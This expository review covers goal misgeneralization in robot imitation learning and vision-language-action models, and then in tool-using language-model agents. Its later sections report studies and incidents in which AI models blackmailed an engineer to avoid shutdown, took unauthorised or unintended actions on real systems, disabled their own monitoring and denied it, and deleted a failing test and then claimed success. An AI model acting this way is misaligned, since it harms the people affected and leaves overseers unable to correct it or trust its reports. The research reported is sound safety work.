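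All of these demonstrations led to the same goal, so ignoring some of them did not change the task, but in other cases it could. If a person puts plates on a low shelf and glasses on a high one that the robot cannot reach yet, a learner that ignores infeasible movements would learn only from the plates. It might learn nothing about the glasses, or learn to put them on the low shelf too. The method also cannot directly distinguish a movement the robot has never tried from one it can never make.

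Another remedy is to tell the demonstrator about the robot's limits. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) uses a model of the robot's dynamics to guide people while they demonstrate and to weight the demonstrations in training. In *FeasibleCap*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) mounted a phone on a handheld gripper. The phone checks whether the target robot could follow the movement. If it could not, the phone vibrates and turns a virtual arm red.

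Yin and colleagues recorded ten demonstrations of each task with this guidance and ten without, then replayed them on a robot arm. Guidance raised the number of successful replays from eight to ten for putting a block in a bin, and from two to six for tossing it in. The remaining failures came from the flick of the wrist that releases the block, which was over before the person could react to the warning.

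In the block-placing demonstrations recorded without guidance, the robot model flagged 83% of the moments as infeasible, yet eight of ten replays succeeded. A block can still reach the bin if the robot moves more slowly than the person did, but a toss depends on speed. Checking whether the robot can match the person's movement therefore does not show whether it will achieve the same result. Yin and colleagues did not train a policy on these demonstrations, so their results concern the quality of the recordings, not what a robot would learn from them.

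### Designed and learned correspondences

These methods must relate one body's data to another's, and researchers disagree about how much of that link people should design. A designed interface might describe every action as a movement of the robot's hand, or require the same gripper for collecting data and for using it. *CEI* (2026), for example, uses standard files that describe each robot's structure to help transfer demonstrations between a simple gripper and a many-fingered hand.

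Ai and colleagues accept that such designs bring immediate gains but expect them to become a bottleneck. A description of hand movements helps little if a task needs the whole body, and a description of contacts fails if the new body cannot make them. They argue that robots should learn what different bodies have in common from much more varied data, as computer vision moved from hand-designed features to learned ones.

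The argument for designed interfaces is largely that such data are scarce. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, a survey by Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), explains that common formats let laboratories reuse expensive recordings. Good records of what each number means also help to distinguish a fault in the model from a mismatch in the equipment. Learned correspondences are less developed, and researchers have not established which data they need. Neither approach solves the problem of contact, since the same command to move a hand slightly forward can make one robot press harder than another.

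*LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of format can matter. Its training data describe robot movements in plain language, such as "move forward 5 cm". A program generates these descriptions from recorded movements using fixed templates. A vision-language model learns to predict the words, and a smaller network learns to produce the motion using the model's internal representations. At run time the robot needs only the motion, so it does not wait for the model to write sentences.

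Zha and colleagues tested the model on three single-arm robots that were absent from its training, with two tasks per robot and 20 trials per task. Without practice on the new robots, it succeeded in more than half the trials on average, about twice the rate of the best comparison model, which had the same architecture and training data but represented actions differently. Publicly released models never completed the tasks. Some of the unsuccessful models also described actions as hand movements, so doing that was not enough for success.

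The model's internal representations of new and familiar robots also overlapped more, but this evidence is open to the same doubts as the plots of human and robot data. The model predicted the new robots' movements with an error of 0.151, against 0.168 for the closest competitor, which is a smaller advantage than it had in the trials. Small differences in prediction may accumulate over a task, so measuring these errors is a poor substitute for running the robot.

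*Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations* (Sridhar, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn to predict extra descriptions of a task alongside the actions. These can be boxes around the relevant objects, phrases such as "move left and down", or a *trace*, which is the path the robot's hand will take across the camera image. In simulation, traces generally helped most. On two physical robots, a model first trained on simulated data from other robots made 28% more progress through its tasks with the extra descriptions than without them.

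In most of the simulated tasks, the descriptions helped more when the model had more data from other robots. The gain was 5% with no such data, 15% with 900 demonstrations per task and 19% with 3,000. But a robot whose gripper was absent from the earlier data still did much worse than one trained on data from its own body. Sridhar and colleagues note that their simulated robots had the same scenes, tasks and range of camera positions, which made their descriptions easier to align.

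The results so far favour mixing hand design with learning. Zha and colleagues wrote the templates by hand, but the model had to learn how the words in them relate to images and motion. Kareer and colleagues used no special method to align people with robots, but they did choose which parts of a hand should stand in for a gripper. The claim that learning alone will eventually do better is still mostly a forecast.

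One advantage of a designed interface is that an engineer can inspect what it leaves out. A trace, for instance, records where a hand goes but not how hard it squeezes, so it cannot show whether the hand placed an egg or crushed it. A trace of someone shaking out the garment would also mislead the slow robot, because unfolding it in stages follows a different path. A learned correspondence may have similar omissions, but an engineer has to find them by testing.

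### What the scores leave out about goals

None of the studies above reports in its main results how many failed or partial runs had the robot pursuing the intended outcome. Zha and colleagues count a run as a success only if the robot completes the whole task, so every kind of failure gets the same score.

Partial credit does not solve this problem. Under the scoring rule for the eggs, a robot that sorts six eggs correctly and then stops earns six points. A robot that packs all twelve at random and leaves the cartons open also averages six. A robot that puts every white egg on the right and every brown egg on the left earns no points for its eggs, although it has learned to separate the colours.

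Kareer and colleagues describe some failures in which the robot pursued the wrong outcome. In one version, only the part of the model that writes subtasks learned from human data. When the subtask was to pick up a spice bottle, the part that controls movement sometimes picked up one already on the tray. When the subtask was to put the necklace in the jewellery box, it sometimes put the necklace in the organiser. When only the movement part learned from human data, the model sometimes wrote the wrong subtask, such as putting the hair clip on top of the dresser. They do not report how often these failures happened.

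Domae and colleagues propose that researchers record why each run failed. They distinguish choosing the wrong goal from mismatched commands, movements that the new body cannot reproduce, and problems during execution, such as a slipping gripper. Assigning a category takes judgement, because a robot that drops a necklace beside the jewellery box may have been heading for the box or for the organiser next to it. For the eggs, researchers could simply report how many of each colour ended up in each carton and how many the robot never packed. Readers could then tell a robot that had learned the wrong rule from one that had learned no rule or had run out of time.

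## Tests of whether robots act on the instruction or on a familiar routine

A robot can complete a task without using its instruction if the scene alone shows what to do. Suppose a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into movements, learns from demonstrations in two scenes. The instruction is always "open the cabinet" in the scene with a cabinet and always "pick up the bottle" in the scene with a bottle. A model that uses only the images can reproduce all the demonstrations, and it will score as well in tests on the same two scenes as a model that understands the instructions.

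Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, describe the problem with an inequality from information theory:

$$I(\ell; a\mid v) \le H(\ell\mid v).$$

Here $\ell$ is the instruction, $a$ the action and $v$ the image. The *conditional entropy* $H(\ell\mid v)$ is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. The *conditional mutual information* $I(\ell;a\mid v)$ is how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the action when the image is already known. It equals $H(\ell\mid v)$ minus the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the action is also known, so it can never exceed $H(\ell\mid v)$.

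In the example, the image alone reveals the instruction, so the uncertainty is zero and the instruction adds no information. If the cabinet and the bottle are in the same scene and each instruction is given half the time, the uncertainty is 1 bit, and a model that ignores the instruction can be right only half the time. If "open the cabinet" is given 95% of the time, the uncertainty falls to 0.29 bits, and a model that always opens the cabinet is right 95% of the time.

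Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) show in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that the lowest loss a model can reach from images alone is at most $H(\ell\mid v)$ higher than the lowest it can reach with the instruction as well. On such data, using the instruction can therefore lower the loss only slightly, but training doesn't prevent a model from using it. A model that relied mainly on the words to choose its task would fit the two scenes as well as one that relied on the images, because each instruction also identifies a scene.

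Lian and colleagues ran a pilot to test how much instructions matter. They trained a model on simulated humanoid-robot data with the instructions hidden, and it succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received the instructions.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of its four groups of tasks, each scene goes with one task, and the model without instructions succeeded in 86.0% to 99.6% of trials. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, ten tasks share a scene, and the same model succeeded in 9.8% of trials, about what it would get by picking a task at random. The model with instructions succeeded in 97.4%.

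These results show that most of the tests could be passed without the instruction. They don't show that the ordinary model ignored it, because the model without instructions was trained separately. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, instead removed the instructions from models that had been trained with them. Average success on LIBERO fell from 97.1% to 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, from 96.9% to 51.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$, and from 94.2% to 18.5% for its predecessor $\pi_0$. The models could often complete the task from the scene alone, but some did so much more often than others.

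### When the request and the scene disagree

In a stricter test, Fang and colleagues gave models new, feasible instructions that differed from the usual task in familiar LIBERO scenes. $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the requested object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the scene's training task in 65.6%. When they removed the training task's object from one group of scenes, the share of trials in which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% across three models, so the familiar object had been diverting the arm.

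Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, found the same preference on physical robots. When they asked for a different object within reach, $\pi_{0.5}$ still went for the original one in 80.8% of trials, and GR00T N1.7, a comparable model from NVIDIA, did so in 94.2%. In simulation, four models did so in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials.

The instruction still had some effect on the models. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on the original LIBERO-Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. A simple classifier could also identify the newly requested object from the models' internal states, even though the new request rarely determined where the arm went.

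### Changes that alter the required action

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, distinguish two kinds of change that robustness scores often combine. A *nuisance* change, such as a rephrased instruction or a differently coloured object, does not alter the required action. A *counterfactual* change, such as swapping two objects' positions or asking for a different object, requires a new action. A robot that repeats a familiar routine will pass tests that use nuisance changes but fail those that use counterfactual changes.

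They tested the published versions of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 on LIBERO-PRO, which adds such changes to LIBERO. Each figure below averages the success rates for four groups of tasks.

| Test | Does the required action change? | $\pi_{0.5}$ | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | No | 96% | 93% |
| Rephrased instruction | No | 96% | 92% |
| Changed appearance of an object | No | 87% | 77% |
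| Swapped positions | Yes | 27% | 1% |
| Changed request | Yes | 26% | 20% |

Chen and colleagues had to correct a fault in the benchmark before running the last test. The released code gave the robot the original instruction but scored it on the changed one, so a robot that did what it was told would fail. After correcting this, they also ran a scripted controller that knew where every object was. On LIBERO-Object with changed instructions, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 11% of trials, but the scripted controller completed 90 of 100, so the instructions were physically possible to follow.

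### What the robot did instead

Chen and colleagues designed 381 probes to find out what the robots did when they failed, and labelled the behaviour of $\pi_{0.5}$ in each. $\pi_{0.5}$ carried out the scene's original task in 52% of probes, a different task from its training in 15%, and a mixture of familiar pieces in about 1%. These shares total 69% before rounding. It did what the change required, or nearly so, in another 27%, and its movement broke down without a coherent plan in only 4%.

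The 69% figure depends on which probes the researchers chose. In 90 of them, a familiar movement could still be right or nearly right, for example because the target had moved only 10 centimetres. Excluding those 90 probes, the share of familiar behaviour rises to 87%. Labelling the runs involved judgement, but a second person who labelled 117 of them agreed with the first on 91% about whether the behaviour was familiar. GR00T N1.7 followed a familiar routine in 73% of the same probes and collapsed more often, in 13%.

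Some tests keep the instruction the same and change only the scene. When Chen and colleagues moved the target by 10 centimetres, $\pi_{0.5}$ usually adjusted and picked it up. When they swapped the positions of the target and another object, it usually went to the target's old position and picked up the other object.

Further probes combined the two changes. If butter stands where the soup used to be, and someone moves the butter 10 centimetres, a robot asked for soup could find the soup, reach for the exact spot where the soup used to stand, or follow the butter. In all nine of these probes, $\pi_{0.5}$ followed the object that had taken the target's place. It was competently using its camera to guide the arm, but towards the wrong object.

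### Reading and replacing internal states

Chen and colleagues also looked for the chosen routine inside the model. They took 45 runs in which $\pi_{0.5}$ had responded to a changed instruction by performing the wrong trained task. For each run, they recorded the internal state used by the part of the model that controls movement and compared it with the states that the ten training instructions produce in the same scene. In 34 of the 45 runs, the closest match was the state for the task the robot had carried out. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22 runs.

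A match of this kind is only a correlation, so the researchers next replaced the state while the robot was moving. At every decision, they gave the model a state computed from the opening image and instruction of another task, but left the real scene and instruction unchanged. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 runs, compared with none of the 200 runs in which the model kept a state from its own task. A similar replacement in GR00T N1.7 redirected 121 of 200 runs.

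This shows that the state influences where the arm goes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the words, because the replacement also contained the other task's image. That image never updated as the arm moved, which may be why no robot completed the other task. Chen and colleagues also kept the image fixed and swapped in only the state from a different instruction, for a single decision. The planned movement shifted more towards the expert's movement for that instruction than towards those for other tasks, with an average similarity of 0.44 against 0.18, where 1 means the same direction.

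### Ignoring the instruction or using it to retrieve a routine

Researchers have two main explanations for these failures. Fang and colleagues hold that the scene triggers a familiar task and the instruction has too little influence to override it. Chen and colleagues hold that the instruction does have influence, but by calling up a memorised routine, which the robot then adjusts by sight. Their evidence includes 30 probes on LIBERO-Goal that changed several parts of an instruction at once. In 21 of them, $\pi_{0.5}$ switched to a different trained task, which a robot that ignored language would not be expected to do.

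In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test in which the explanations predict different movements. Suppose, for example, that a robot has learned to fetch soup from the left of a table and butter from the right. It is then asked for butter in the scene where it learned to fetch soup, but with the butter at the back and another object on the right. A robot that follows the scene will go left, one that repeats its routine for butter will go right, and one that looks for the butter will go to the back.

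The table shows where six models first closed the gripper in tests of this kind. The remaining trials ended elsewhere.

| Model | Usual place for the scene's task | Requested object's old training place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 84% | 15% | 0% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 2% | 96% | 0% |
| $\pi_0$ | 0% | 99% | 0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 18% | 79% | 1% |

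Each explanation is therefore right about some models, and $\pi_{0.5}$ shows both failures. The result also makes earlier tests harder to interpret, because a robot that had learned to fetch both soup and butter from the left would go to the soup when asked for butter under either explanation. Some of the trials in which Jiang and colleagues saw the arm keep to the original object may be ambiguous in this way.

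Both failures appear in a single task in *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), where models had to choose between an upper and a lower object. An older version of GR00T had learned to reach down for the red object, and it still reached down in response to the word "red" when the red object was at the top. It chose correctly in only 5% of trials that named a colour, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the word must have affected its choice. Another model, Being-H0.5, tended to take the upper object whatever the instruction.

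Robots can still fall back on familiar routines when their training makes the instruction necessary. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed the training scenes in *RoboFollow* so that each allows 4 to 16 tasks. The scene alone leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO. With an empty instruction, $\pi_{0.5}$'s average score for choosing the right target or action fell from 55.7% to 12.3%, so it had learned to use the words. But in scenes that tested phrases such as "to the left of", swapping the objects' positions lowered its score from 99.1% to 45.5% and $\pi_0$'s from 98.2% to zero.

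The choice of remedy depends on which explanation applies. Fang and colleagues compare the movements a model plans with and without the instruction, and exaggerate the difference. This raised the share of trials in which $\pi_{0.5}$ touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5%. But if the instruction leads the model to an object's old location, exaggerating its effect can make performance worse. When Zhang and colleagues applied the method to scenes with swapped objects, the number of trials in which $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 of 50. It mostly went to the butter, which was in the soup's old place.

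Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction influences the movement. One passes through the parts of the model that represent the image and can mark where the named object is, while the other runs directly from the words to the movement. In 200 trials with moved targets, the unaltered $\pi_{0.5}$ reached the target 29 times. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to zero, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The model could use the image to find the object, but the direct route often sent the arm to the old place. When the objects were in their usual places, the model still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, which is why ordinary tests had not revealed the conflict.

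Some evidence suggests the same trade-off in training methods. LangForce trains a model to choose actions from which the instruction can be inferred better than from the image alone. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *APT* that it succeeded in 21% of LIBERO-PRO trials with changed requests, compared with 1% for $\pi_{0.5}$, but in only 7% of trials with swapped positions, compared with 21% for $\pi_{0.5}$. The gain on changed requests is uncertain, because Chen and colleagues measured 26% for $\pi_{0.5}$ on that test after correcting the benchmark.

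The data alone do not determine which shortcut a model learns. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some models did the task they had seen from that angle in training instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA never did this, but versions of it built on other vision-language models did. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, SmolVLA nearly always followed the scene rather than the instruction, so a model that resists one misleading cue may still follow another.

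### Pairing one instruction with scenes that need different actions

Chen and colleagues argue that a robot will keep retrieving familiar routines as long as each instruction is paired with only one narrow set of movements. They propose showing the robot the same instruction in scenes that require different actions. In simulation, they mirrored or shifted the objects in a training scene, transformed the recorded path of the robot's hand to match, and replayed it. They kept the new demonstration only if the robot completed the task. They also trained the model on each original demonstration and its altered version in the same update, so that it had to fit both.

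With swapped positions, average success rose from 36% to 59%. Most of the gain came from the new demonstrations, which raised success to 56% without the paired updates. Success with changed requests rose less, from 21% to 28%. Part of the network was frozen in all these models, so the starting figures differ from those for the published $\pi_{0.5}$.

Training on all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them barely changed success with swapped positions in three groups of tasks and lowered it in the fourth. Further training by trial and error, with a reward for completing the original tasks, moved the ordinary model's scores on the changed tasks by at most four points.

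Chen and colleagues used a physical arm to compare models that were each trained on 400 demonstrations of putting one of four objects in a box. One model was trained on 100 demonstrations per object in a single layout. The others were trained on 25 demonstrations per object in each of four layouts.

| Test on the physical arm | One layout | Four layouts | Four layouts, paired updates |
|---|---|---|---|
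| Original layout | 40/40 | 37/40 | 37/40 |
| Rephrased instruction | 19/20 | 20/20 | 20/20 |
| Positions absent from training | 3/40 | 30/40 | 35/40 |

Tests using only the original layout and a rephrased instruction would have shown almost no difference between the three. The large gain at new positions shows that varied layouts help. It is weaker evidence for the theory about instructions, because a robot that has practised reaching for objects in four places might also do better at a fifth for simpler reasons, such as having learned a wider range of movements.

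In their first version of the remedy for LIBERO-Object, Chen and colleagues mirrored the scenes from front to back. This changed the required action but left the most prominent objects in similar parts of the image. Success on the original tasks fell from 94% to 24%. The instruction alone no longer determined which of two movements was right, and the images gave the model too little information to choose between them.

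Adding a shift made the mirrored scenes look clearly different and brought success on the original tasks back to 97%, but success with swapped positions was still only 2% in that trial. That rate became high on LIBERO-Object only in the main experiments, which trained one model on all four groups of tasks. The remedy therefore needs scenes that look different, but they are not enough on their own.

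Retraining also teaches only the distinctions that the data contain. When the instruction named a new destination, the published $\pi_{0.5}$ put the object in the old one in 29 of 30 trials, and the retrained model did so in 3 of 30. When the instruction named a new object, both models still picked up the bowl. Every instruction in that group of training tasks had mentioned the same black bowl, so the tasks could be done without learning what the word "bowl" meant. Similarly, the game-playing agents learned to run to the end of a level because the coin was always there during training.

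### New settings, but the same body

These tests show that a new setting can change what a robot does in response to an instruction without making its movements less skilful. They also come close to meeting Shah and colleagues' stricter standard, which requires that the agent could have done the intended task. Zhang and colleagues strengthened the route through the image and suppressed the direct route without retraining $\pi_{0.5}$. Its success with swapped objects on LIBERO-Object rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, so in many of its failures the robot probably had the skill it needed but used it on the wrong object.

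Each robot kept its arm, gripper and controls throughout, so the tests do not show how well a specification works in a new body. Keeping the hardware the same makes the results easier to interpret, since unfamiliar hardware cannot have caused a failure. With a new gripper, a robot might retrieve an old routine but carry it out badly, and an observer would see only the clumsy movement. Chen and colleagues studied robots fine-tuned on a narrow set of tasks, and note that they have not tested general-purpose robots without such training.

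A robot's body could also become a misleading cue. Gerigk and colleagues note that in data from many robots, a task can become tied to a particular body, just as it can to a scene or a camera angle. If one arm always packs boxes in the training data and another always wipes tables, the sight of the arm identifies the task, and the instruction again adds no information. To test for this, an experimenter could put a box and a cloth in front of each arm and ask it to do the other arm's usual task. If an arm skilfully did its own usual task instead, despite being able to do the other, its body would have changed the instruction's meaning.

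## Language models moved from conversation to acting with tools

In a conversation, a language model can only write text, and a person decides what to do with it. An engineer can give the same model a new body, without new hardware, by connecting it to *tools*, which are programs that send emails, delete files or fill in forms when the model writes the right command. The model is then an *agent*, and its text can take effect without anyone reading it first.

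*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) gives the example of a user with an almost full disk who asks for help deleting files to free as much space as possible. The user assumes that important files will be kept, just as someone who asks for a clear table assumes that the dishes won't be broken. If a model in a conversation recommends deleting everything, the user can ignore the advice, but an agent that makes the same choice deletes the files.

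In these cases, the specification that moves to the new setting combines the user's request with what developers taught the model about how to behave. Developers have often taught this in conversations, where safety mostly means refusing harmful requests. That lesson has no obvious counterpart in many tasks with tools. In another of Plaut's examples, a user asks an agent to send firefighters to a burning building. Refusing could be one of the least safe responses, and the agent has to follow the proper emergency procedure.

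### Safety training without tools

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why models in Anthropic's Claude 4 family sometimes did serious harm in staged dilemmas. In one test, an agent with access to a company's email learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful option in an average of 22% of trials across this test and two others, which gave it the chance to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime. Nearly all of the Claude 4 models' harmlessness training had consisted of conversations without tools.

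Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The harmlessness training might have encouraged the wrong behaviour, or training for other skills might have. Or the harmlessness training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. They favour the third explanation. In the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which suggests that the training had partly tied good behaviour to the character called Claude.

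Their case against the second explanation is weaker. They point out that harmful behaviour kept falling during further reinforcement learning, but that run used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it doesn't rule out that training for coding or tool use had increased harmful behaviour.

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives some evidence for that possibility. Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model, initially leaked information in 4.6% of trials in a similar staged dilemma. After training on adversarial examples of tool use, it leaked in about 24%, whether or not the examples were filtered. Training on examples that were harmless from the start raised the rate to 15.5%. The damage was narrow, since none of the models schemed in a separate set of tests. Plaut cites earlier studies in which further training on harmless data made a model less safe in ordinary conversation, so tool use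 may not be the cause.

Plaut's experiments used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, another simulates the tools, and a third scores the result for safety and helpfulness. All 19 open-weight models he tested (models anyone can download) scored poorly on safety. They usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering the information they needed. An agent asked to raise a patient's metformin dose, for example, should first look up the correct dose in the medical records.

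These low scores suggest that developers' safety training does not reliably extend to tool use. Plaut did not score the same models in conversation, so the scores do not measure how much safety was lost in the move from conversation to tool use.

### Teaching the reasons as well as the actions

To fix the problem, Kutasov and colleagues first wrote thousands of dilemmas resembling the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on the transcripts in which the model behaved well. This helped surprisingly little. Training worked much better when the transcripts also showed the model reasoning about its ethical obligations, although its actions were equally good in both sets.

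They then tried conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and asks for advice. The model has no tools in these conversations and nothing of its own at stake. The table shows the rate of harmful choices in the tests with tools. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good actions | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
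| Test-like dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations giving users advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The work's summary gives the last figure as zero, but the detailed results imply about 1%. Either way, training the model only on conversations changed what it did with tools, and this took about 1/28 as much data as training it on the test-like dilemmas.

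The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues had a Claude model draft each answer in these conversations and then rewrite it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. After training on the same conversations without the rewriting, the rate of harmful choices was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Because training on the rewritten conversations did carry over to tool use, the lack of tools in the original harmlessness training cannot be the whole explanation for the failures.

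Two further experiments support the view that broader training helps. In one, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In the other, Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary harmlessness exercises and added descriptions of tools that were of no use for the user's request. The models then improved somewhat faster on the tests with tools. But the researchers also made the background instructions more varied, so the gain may not have come from the tool descriptions.

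A model may score low on the staged dilemmas because it learned to act ethically, or because it learned only to avoid the bait in scenarios of this type. The same ambiguity produces goal misgeneralization in games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. In situations far from that training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with broader training. Among the experimental models, the one trained on advice did best on a wider assessment of misaligned behaviour. That result is better evidence that a value carried over than the 1% score on the dilemmas.

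Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they tested for a limited set of failures and worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. Later case studies by Anthropic describe other failures that persisted despite progress on blackmail. Agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person acting for them.

### Whether safe habits survive further training

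Developers keep training their models after teaching them to be safe, so a value that reaches the new setting may still fade there. Plaut tested this with four open-weight models. He trained them on pairs of attempts at ToolEmu tasks, first favouring the safer attempt in each pair and later the more helpful one. Half of the tasks served for training and the other half for testing. He measured how much of the safety gain persisted as

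$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)},$$

where $S$ stands for safety training alone, $H$ for helpfulness training alone, and $S,H$ for safety training followed by helpfulness training. Suppose that, on ToolEmu's scale from 0 to 3, helpfulness training alone gives a safety score of 1.0 and safety training alone gives 2.5. If the model scores 2.26 after both, its persistence is 1.26 / 1.5, or 84%. This was the persistence that Plaut found.

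He had expected helpfulness training to undo most of the gain, as it had in earlier studies of conversation. His result is encouraging for developers who teach safety in the setting where the model will work. Both stages of his training used tools, so the result is not evidence that safety carries over from conversation.

The safer models were less helpful, and training for safety and helpfulness together did not remove the trade-off. Yet an agent could often be both safe and helpful by using its tools to gather information and then offering the user clear options. The training data contained examples of this strategy, but the models did not adopt it.

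### A reward model that teaches one model and not another

Developers usually train language models with a *reward model*, a second network that has learned to score answers from people's comparisons of them. The language model writes answers, and training makes those that score above its average more likely. A reward model that learned from conversations may be unreliable at scoring actions. When Kutasov and colleagues used the reward model from Claude's training to select good transcripts of agents, the model trained on those transcripts did worse than one trained on transcripts that a language model had selected. They believe the reward model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in that setting.

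A reward model's usefulness also depends on which language model learns from it. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a construction that adapts easily to the full-disk example. Suppose an agent can ask which files matter, list the largest files and offer a choice, or delete everything. The intended reward is 1 for asking or listing and 0 for deleting. One reward model gives 1 only for asking, and another gives 1 only for listing.

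Now take two language models. The first asks 50% of the time, lists 0.01% of the time and otherwise deletes. The second lists 50% of the time, asks 0.01% of the time and otherwise deletes. Both start with the same average intended reward. In the simplest kind of policy, where each response has its own adjustable score, the first step of training changes the score of response $y$ in proportion to

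$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the probability of the response, $r(y)$ its reward and $\bar r$ the model's current average reward. The table shows this quantity for the response that each reward model favours.

| | Reward model that favours asking | Reward model that favours listing |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that often asks | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Language model that often lists | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

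Each language model initially learns 2,500 times faster from one of the two reward models than from the other. With the slower one, nearly everything the language model writes scores 0, so training has almost nothing to reinforce and the model keeps deleting files about half the time. The reward models are mirror images of each other, so which one works better depends on the language model being trained.

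Razin and colleagues call the spread of scores over a model's own answers the *reward variance*. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to one over the cube root of this variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. Training can be slow even with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, because it may give the likely answers almost the same score.

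Their experiments are consistent with the theory. They trained several language models with each of four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the largest true improvement differed between language models. Training with the highest-variance reward model always raised that model's own scores the most, but it ranked answers poorly, and the true reward did not rise to match. All of these experiments used another network in place of human judgement.

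If the variance is too low, the score hardly moves and a developer can see that training has stalled. If the variance is high but the ranking is poor, the score climbs while the model learns something other than what people wanted, so the goal's meaning changes without a visible sign of failure.

All of this work concerned written answers, not agents. A model that gains tools begins to produce long sequences of commands, and a reward model that gave clearly different scores to its conversational answers may give most of these sequences similar scores. Unlike the frozen rewards in the half-cheetah experiments, such a reward model could fail to train a new learner even if it ranked every sequence correctly.

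### Unintended actions on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites during testing and internal use. In some cases, Claude ran commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. In others, it worked around a restriction on data or a limit on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

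In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a tip about a homicide through a local police department's website, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact details blank. The model had seen nobody, but it wrote a plausible message and submitted it without visibly malfunctioning.

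More serious incidents had come to light earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one agent later denied having done so.

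Incident reports like these include only the cases that somebody noticed. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, instead searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported that the tests were converted.

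### What incident reports cannot settle

A rate is hard to estimate from these incidents. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four security incidents, or one in 47,000. It missed the fourth because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from ordinary training, and found no further cases as severe. The four incidents therefore amount to one in 120 million transcripts. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no chance to do anything similar. Neither rate predicts how often an agent would overstep when given the chance.

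Zhang's 2% has a clearer denominator, but the sessions came from one public collection and the traffic of Transluce, which ran the study. Agents used for other work or by other people may behave differently.

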